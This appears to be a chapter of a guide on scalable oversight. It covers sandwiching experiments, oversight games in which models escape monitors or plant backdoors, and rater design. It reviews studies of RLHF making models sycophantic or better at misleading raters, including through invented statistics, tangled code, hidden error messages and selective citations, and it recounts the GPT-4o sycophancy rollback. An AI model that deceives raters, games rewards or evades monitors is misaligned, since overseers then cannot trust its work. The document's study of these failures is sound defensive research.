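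The figures depend heavily on the choice of baseline and ceiling. Combining four people's answers, with more weight on the more confident ones, changes the gap recovered to 50% on the exam questions and 83% on the reading test. The 90% ceiling for the exam questions is a guess at what a committee of experts would score, which nobody had measured. If the committee's true score were 80%, an individual with the assistant would have recovered 80% of the gap instead of 55%.

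Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant from each of the two groups of five. These two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and sandwiching requires raters who know less than the model. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Removing them was reasonable given that requirement, but it also made cases where the assistant failed to help harder to see.

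The design was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question. People supervising a superhuman model would have to decide for themselves when their method had become reliable. Seeing the answers probably taught participants little about the subjects, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but it did let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

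The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims that the model made confidently, because they could not check them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use, and that the experiment was valuable because it showed that researchers could study the problem with existing models.

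### A 2026 experiment with simulated users

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to people who ask an AI system to build a website but cannot specify or check professional software. The system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks a few options, or answers that they don't know or don't care. The system then writes a requirements document for the website. The score is the share of the intended requirements that the document satisfies.

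The headline result is a 54% relative improvement with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a score of 0.359 for ordinary conversation to 0.554. If a perfect score is the ceiling, this closes 30% of the gap between ordinary conversation and the ceiling. The equivalent figure is 34% with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. No condition measured what expert supervision would achieve, so the true ceiling may be lower.

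AI models played most of the human roles in this sandwiching experiment. In the main test of 37 cases, DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did the grading. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user against real interactions, but unlike a real person, it has the full list of requirements in front of it and does not get bored. The experiment is better evidence that small questions can draw out what a user wants than that real people can supervise software they do not understand.

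### As the gap widens

A sandwiching experiment tests oversight at one gap in ability between model and rater, and a technique that works at that gap may fail at a larger one. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how fast oversight deteriorates as the gap grows by having AI models play four games, each between an attacker trying to defeat oversight and a guard trying to stop it. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge acts as guard. In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program for a planted flaw. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

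Every model received Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the attacker's is H, the guard wins with probability

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model in different units. Engels and colleagues compared each model's game ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 400-point lead in general rating would win about ten of every eleven votes. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general rating, then level off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

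Fitted lines gave the following estimates for a guard facing an attacker 400 general points stronger:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would succeed half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates already allow for intermediate models, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each will both succeed only 49% of the time. Success generally fell further as the attacker grew stronger.

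The reasons for failure differed between games. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers gained mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. In Debate, stronger judges did better on most question sets, while stronger debaters gained little. A project should therefore run its own task with several models of different strengths and plot the gap recovered and the false approvals against the difference in ability. A single good result might come from a point just before performance declines.

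These numbers are weak evidence about human raters. The guards were AI models, the attackers followed instructions to misbehave, and the 400-point figures come from fitted curves.

### When nobody can set the ceiling

Sandwiching needs somebody who can grade the result, which becomes a problem when a model outperforms every expert. Cotra argued that if a technique had worked in several subjects and with raters of several skill levels, it had a good chance of still working as models went from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. The estimates from the four games are a reason not to extend this argument to much stronger models.

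Specialists may still be able to provide partial ground truth when nobody can supply the full answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks too broad for any one expert, where specialists can often rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. A model that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if it picks that option on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on about 30% and its accuracy is about 70%. This calculation fails if specialists tend to rule out the options that are easiest to reject. It also requires a fixed list of options, which some tasks, such as writing a new mathematical proof, don't have.

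On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Many of the problems were open, so they had no answer key. As a partial substitute, OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42% of the main results have such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had included a Lean proof for every result.

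OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

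Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only errors that somebody found and judged fatal within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs that had not been checked in Lean. These are slow to read, and even experts may not understand some of them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions no known literature on how to extend human oversight to such large volumes of AI output.

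A computer can confirm that a Lean proof establishes its formal statement, but people must still check that the statement matches the claim in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a case from OpenAI's separate work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, so readers could not rely on it to verify that argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

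The same question arose when OpenAI claimed a result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, in a 1,147-page manuscript. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, the outside assessments mainly checked that the Lean statements matched the claims in words. The post accepts that check but disputes OpenAI's description of what the results mean for physics.

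The mathematics release could supply part of a sandwiching test. Researchers could take results with Lean proofs, have people confirm that the formal statements match the papers, hide the Lean code, and ask other mathematicians to judge the papers with and without an AI assistant. But all or nearly all of these papers would be correct, so the experiment could measure how often raters reject good work but not how often they approve bad work. Measuring that requires wrong proofs, and the three withdrawn papers are too few. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If the model's failed proofs came with them, researchers would have realistic errors to mix in. Until then, they would have to plant errors in correct proofs, and these may be easier to spot than the model's own undetected errors.

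## Collecting feedback from unaided raters, and the signs that they are being fooled

A sandwiching test compares the ratings people make with help to the ratings they make alone. Many projects collect only unaided ratings, and seemingly routine choices, such as time limits and pay, affect how easily a model can exploit its raters' mistakes.

### Who rates, and for how long

Experts are expensive, so a common compromise is to hire people with some relevant skill and then test them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. To judge answers about long texts, they hired 45 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork, including teachers, writers, editors and students. To judge programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering.

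Everyone first rated ten practice items. Wen and colleagues dropped people who agreed blindly with the model, submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's, or tested programs with malformed input. This left 35 raters for the texts and 10 for the programs. The rating page also blocked copying, so that raters couldn't paste a program into ChatGPT and submit its judgement as their own.

Raters had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ten minutes for a program. Wen and colleagues note that ratings on public sites such as Chatbot Arena often come from anonymous users who spend only about a minute.

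In a hundred hours, raters can produce 2,000 three-minute ratings or 600 ten-minute ones. The 2,000 shorter ratings are more useful if hurried raters make unrelated mistakes, but less useful if haste pushes everyone towards the same shortcut. A project can find out which is happening by having raters spend three times as long on a random sample of items and counting how many verdicts change.

### Scores, comparisons and "I cannot tell"

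Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, and it avoids differences in how raters use a scale, such as one person's 4 out of 5 being another's 3. But raters comparing two wrong answers still pick a winner, so a project that collects only comparisons cannot count false approvals. A project can train on comparisons and also ask raters whether each answer in a sample is correct.

Raters who must choose will guess when they don't know, and offering "I cannot tell" as an option removes some guesses. Wen and colleagues had raters judge outputs on a five-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly right, with "unsure" in the middle, and counted only the top two points as approval.

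The project then has to decide how to use "unsure" verdicts in training. Counting them as rejections has the same drawback as telling raters to penalise whatever they don't understand. If the project discards them, the reward model still scores such answers by extrapolating from the ones raters felt able to judge. When the budget allows, sending the item to someone with more time or knowledge is better than either option.

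### Paying for accuracy

Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a text question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs the pay also depended on confidence:

| Verdict on a program | If correct | If incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater guessing at random would expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting ignorance. Claiming certainty always pays best on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities.

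To reward raters for reporting their confidence honestly, a payment scheme has to penalize wrong verdicts given with certainty. For example, a project could pay $8 for a certain verdict that is right and nothing if it is wrong, $7.50 or $3.50 for a verdict given with 75% confidence, and $6 for "unsure". On average, a rater then earns most by choosing "unsure" when their chance of being right is below 62.5%, and by choosing certainty only when it is above 87.5%.

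Paying raters for accuracy requires items with known answers. If most items don't have them, a project can mix in some that do and base pay on those, as long as raters can't recognise them. Paying raters for agreeing with one another is simpler, but it rewards them for predicting what other people will say, including their mistakes.

### Repeated ratings and agreement checks

When several people rate the same item, they can agree because they make the same mistakes, though many projects treat agreement as a sign of quality. In the programming data from Wen and colleagues, two raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement, but a rater's judgement had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. If raters' mistakes had been unrelated, the correlation between their judgements would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of the extra agreement must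 have come from shared mistakes. In a pilot study, raters had relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so different people probably missed the same bugs.

Majority voting can make the training data worse when each rater is more likely than not to be fooled. If each rater has a 70% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a plain right one, a majority of five independent raters will prefer the wrong answer 84% of the time.

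Working conditions are another possible source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained strain could change what raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions could shift in the same direction. Someone who has spent the morning labelling violent content might judge a comforting reply differently in the afternoon. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and there is much less about comparing chatbot answers. Available datasets usually don't record raters' workload, breaks or earlier tasks. A project that records these from the start can later check whether verdicts drift over a shift, for instance by showing some items again on another day.

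### How training magnifies a modest error

If raters prefer the confident wrong answer 70% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores it higher than the other answer by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.2, this factor is (7/3)⁵, or about 69. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often will then give the wrong one about 98.6% of the time.

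| Wrong answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 41% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, then at β = 1 it only copies the raters' preference. Stronger optimisation (a lower β) makes it follow that preference almost every time, even though a sizeable minority of raters don't share it. Training on the majority votes of five raters would widen the lead to 1.64, and with β = 0.2 and the same even start, the model would give almost no right answers.

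Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, m₀ the average over the others, and Z the average over all of them. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

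p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, which gives such a model some protection against this increase. The bottom row of the table shows that strong optimisation can overcome this protection.

A lower average rating for bad answers is not enough either, because exp(r/β) gives disproportionate weight to the highest scores. Suppose right answers always score 1, while wrong answers score 3 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers then average only 0.15. If 10% of answers are wrong at the start, training at β = 1 reduces that to about 7%, but training at β = 0.2 raises it to about 99%. A developer who tried β = 1 first would see an improvement and might conclude that stronger training, with a lower β, was safe.

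Shapira and colleagues report that in their computational experiments, reward models often favoured agreement and behaviour drifted in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above its starting level. This requires detecting agreement with a false belief, so it cannot help with errors that nobody has learned to recognise.

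### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens to real people. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage from the QuALITY reading test, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a set of programming challenges with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers used the answer key and the tests to determine whether the model's answers and programs were correct.

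They trained the question-answering model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they automatically rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated the raters' habit of writing a few simple tests, and it matched their verdicts better than true correctness did.

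The raters then judged outputs for 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written what. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False approvals among wrong outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
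| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model's task-specific training, the raters' error rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. It wasn't due to laziness either, since raters of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

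The raters' comments show how training changed the outputs. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented supporting evidence, such as plausible statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was right, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

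As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, and people rated the models' answers to 160 sampled questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, raters often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", because the training had rewarded the answer but not the explanation.

### The dispute over that experiment

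Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up challenging it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site. While re-running the training, they noticed that their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause was in the code, which cut each story off so early that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to find the answer, according to a check with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so the reward could not teach the model to answer correctly.

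They then fixed the setting that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave the story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased.

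Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the challenge, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said cutting off long texts is common in training software, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

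The challenge does weaken the study as evidence about training at well-funded companies, which would try to avoid such cuts. In the reading task the model also knew less than its raters, who at least had the whole passage, so the task is a poor example of a model hiding what it knows. It is still a good example of what happens when a reward carries no information about the truth. The model learns to make its arguments sound more persuasive, because that is all the reward measures.

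The challengers did not repeat the human ratings. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and without new ratings the re-run does not show whether those had become more convincing. The challengers also did not retrain the programming model. About a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short, and a tight limit on the length of its answers may have encouraged dense code. But the forum version says its authors would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original study.

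### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters miss things partly because their time is limited, and partly because a model working as an agent may act where they cannot look. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. For each package, the assistant can run the installation openly, run it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the package, the rater has to guess what happened.

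To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose half of all installations fail, and a rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the package.

| What happens | True value | What the log shows | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 3 | Success | 3 |
| It fails openly | −2 | An error | −2 |
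| It fails and the error is hidden | −3 | Nothing | −0.3 |
| The assistant skips it | 0 | Nothing | −0.3 |

Installing openly is worth 0.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Installing with errors hidden is worth 0, but the rater values it at 1.35, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding would stop earning the higher rating only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their own version, and in simulation the trained assistant changed its behaviour exactly where they predicted.

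A suspicious rater creates a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally prints nothing, but the assistant can choose a setting that prints a very long log. A rater who takes the lack of output to mean the installation was skipped will give correct work a low rating, so the assistant learns to print the log even though the rater would rather not see it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step. If the rater is too trusting, the assistant can skip the installation and still get credit for it.

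They call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. To define them, they compare the value that the rater expects with the true value. Where the rater expects too much, the difference is the overestimate. Where the rater expects too little, it is the underestimate. Averaged over everything a model does,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Compared with the best possible model, a model shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more and its apparent value is higher. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less and its true value is lower.

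Their main theorem covers cases where what happens fully determines what the rater sees. Suppose the truly best model does not look best to the rater, and training favours a model that is not truly the best. The favoured model then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best model. By the equation, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. A larger overestimate with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate with a lower true value is overjustification. The result extends to Direct Preference Optimization.

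The mathematics assumes that a rater's choices are consistent apart from random errors, but real people are less consistent. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic, so real failures could be at least as bad as those in the theory. They observe that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Telling raters about tricks the model has already used brings them slightly closer to this, but it may also make them suspicious when the model leaves something out for honest reasons.

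### Crediting feedback to what raters believed

A developer who knew what a rater thought had happened could apply the rating to that event instead of the real one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They believed they had seen a grasp, so their approval is good evidence that they value grasping. A developer who knew of the mistake could then reward real grasps.

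Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that a rating adds up the value of the features that the rater believes are present. Suppose a rater gives one clip a 5, believing it shows a quick grasp, and another a 4, believing it shows a slow grasp. A grasp is then worth 4 and speed is worth 1. If the hand in the first clip was quick but never held the ball, the clip's true value is 1, and the developer can correct the score without asking for a new rating.

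This works only if the raters' beliefs vary enough. If every clip looked to them like either a quick grasp or a slow miss, the developer could infer from their scores that the two features are worth 5 together, but not how much each is worth. Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. They also show that a developer doesn't need an exact model of the rater, as long as the approximate model can express everything the exact one could. They suggest building the approximate model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical.

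Lang and colleagues had already tried a simpler version on the two installation examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. Taking those beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three of the four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so the ratings could not show that the rater would object to the suppression.

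With real people, we don't know what the rater believes. A simple approximation is to have raters write a sentence about what they think the model did, and to compare a sample of those sentences with complete records of its actions.

### GPT-4o and the approval of users

The best-documented case in a widely used product came from its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

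The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

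Several checks failed to stop the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the evaluation and trial results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial could hardly have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked.

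OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, which it called an early assessment, and it does not measure how much each change contributed. ChatGPT's users also differ from paid raters, because nobody trains them, pays them for accuracy or asks them to judge truth, and they often rate replies about their own lives. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products but doubting that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how often training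 on paid raters' feedback does so.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign that raters are being fooled is that their approval rises while correctness stays flat. To detect this, a project has to measure both at every stage of training, on questions whose answers are hidden from the raters.

The other main sign that raters are being fooled is that their accuracy falls on the trained model's outputs. The comparison is fair if the same people rate a shuffled mixture of outputs from before and after training, don't know which is which, and never see a question twice. Wen and colleagues did all this, and they compared false approvals only on questions that both versions had got wrong. They found that false approvals of programs rose from about 30% to 48%. Detecting a rise that large reliably takes roughly 110 wrong outputs from each version, but detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400,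 so a small pilot can easily miss a real increase.

Raters' accuracy on wrong outputs can also fall without the model having learned to mislead them. If training removes the easy errors, the ones that remain are harder to spot. Suppose a model used to get 400 of 1,000 answers wrong and raters approved half of those. If it now gets 100 wrong and they approve 80, the false approval rate has risen from 50% to 80%, but the number of wrong answers approved has fallen from 200 to 80. The removal of easy errors can't explain the drop in accuracy if raters approve a larger number of wrong answers than before, or if correctness hasn't improved.

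Some signs that raters are being fooled appear before the overall scores change. The trained model's programs may pass the tests that raters write but fail hidden ones, or become harder to read without becoming more capable. Raters may become more confident in wrong outputs. A model that falls into an odd pattern, such as nearly always answering B, may have stopped using the question.

When there is no answer key, a project can draw a random sample of approved outputs at each stage and have experts spend hours checking each one, without telling them which stage it came from. If a growing share fails this check, the project should stop training on the ratings until it knows what the raters are missing.

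## Making the model's work easier to check

When a project finds that its raters are approving wrong outputs, it can also change what the raters see. It can require the model to show evidence, split the work into pieces small enough to judge, or train the model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. A project can add a critic (a model that points out flaws in another model's output), but none of these methods requires one.

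### Answers that come with quotations

To check a factual answer unaided, a rater has to research the question, and two raters may read different pages and disagree. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to spare raters this work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote from pages. The browser saved each quotation with the page's title. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from its saved quotations, and raters saw both. They then had to judge only whether the quotations supported the answer. This is easier than judging whether the answer is true, and raters agree about it more often.

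The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, most of which they used to train a reward model. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the model's answers to those people had written using the same browser. With the references removed, raters preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

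*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system whose software lets the model quote only text that appears word for word in a retrieved page. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed any other information to be convinced.

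Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. Human reference answers to the factual questions scored 83.5%. The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure could be off by six or seven points. GopherCite did better when it was set to reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, its two scores rose to about 90% and 80%.

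### A real quotation and a false answer

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported. In a separate check, raters compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones and judged only 22% to be true, so more than three in five of the approved answers must have been false.

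Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true. The format also encourages these answers, because a true answer needs a page to quote, and a search is unlikely to find a page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

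A more serious problem arises when a model quotes one study that found an effect and leaves out several that failed to repeat it. The rater sees a real quotation from a real journal. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation, as the raters did, so it could not mark down a quotation that the next paragraph of the source contradicts. Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expected more capable models to make this worse. They also worried that citations make answers look more authoritative, so that people rely too much on incorrect answers.

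WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Its developers credit the search engine's filtering and their instruction to raters to favour reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the choice of sources may explain only part of the gap. WebGPT still made mistakes of this kind. Asked about wishes, it said that the power of thought can make them come true.

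Developers have long since replaced both models, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current research assistant cites a source wrongly. A project can measure that for its own model by having someone check a random sample of approved answers, opening each source, reading the text around the quotation and searching for evidence against the claim. The results should separate quotations that do not support the answer from those that support a false one. Clearer instructions to raters may reduce the unsupported answers. Reducing supported but false answers requires better sources, or someone assigned to look for opposing evidence.

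Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to quote the occupations of every president. Rejecting every answer that lacks a supporting quotation would teach the model to avoid such claims.

### Summarising a book in pieces

Quotations don't help much when a judgement depends on a whole book. To rate a summary of a novel properly, a person would first have to read the novel, which often runs to more than 100,000 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times as much per item as their recursive method.

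1. Software cuts the book into short sections.
2. The model summarises each section, with its summaries of earlier sections as background. Raters compare two summaries of the same section and judge them only against the text that the model received.
3. The software joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the joined text. Raters again compare two versions and read only the joined summaries.
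4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those from any single step, because errors from every step carried through to the end.

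Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person who faces a question too hard for them breaks it into smaller questions, has copies of the current model answer these, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than the model alone. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation. In the next round the person works with copies of the improved model, so each smaller question can be as hard as the original was in the round before. The person has to split questions well and combine the answers correctly, but never has to solve the whole problem.

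The book project used a simpler version. A fixed rule split the task, training began with the smallest pieces, and the researchers never trained a model to summarise a whole book in one step. The results support the idea that people can supervise a task in parts when it is too long to supervise whole. They are weaker evidence that people can split hard questions well in general, because there is an obvious way to divide a book.

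### How small errors add up

Suppose a model writes a research report whose conclusion depends on 20 smaller claims, and a rater judges each claim correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the rater has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of judging all 20 correctly.

Having several people judge each claim and taking the majority verdict repairs much of this, provided that their mistakes are unrelated:

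| Raters per claim | Each verdict correct | All 20 correct | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 36% | 20 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 86% | 60 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 100 |

Extra raters help much less when they make the same mistakes. If 4% of claims contain an error that fools everybody, raters will judge each claim correctly at most 96% of the time, however many of them vote, and all 20 claims correctly at most 44% of the time. Catching shared mistakes, like those of the programming raters in the study by Wen and colleagues, requires a different kind of check, such as running the program or sending a sample of claims to an expert.

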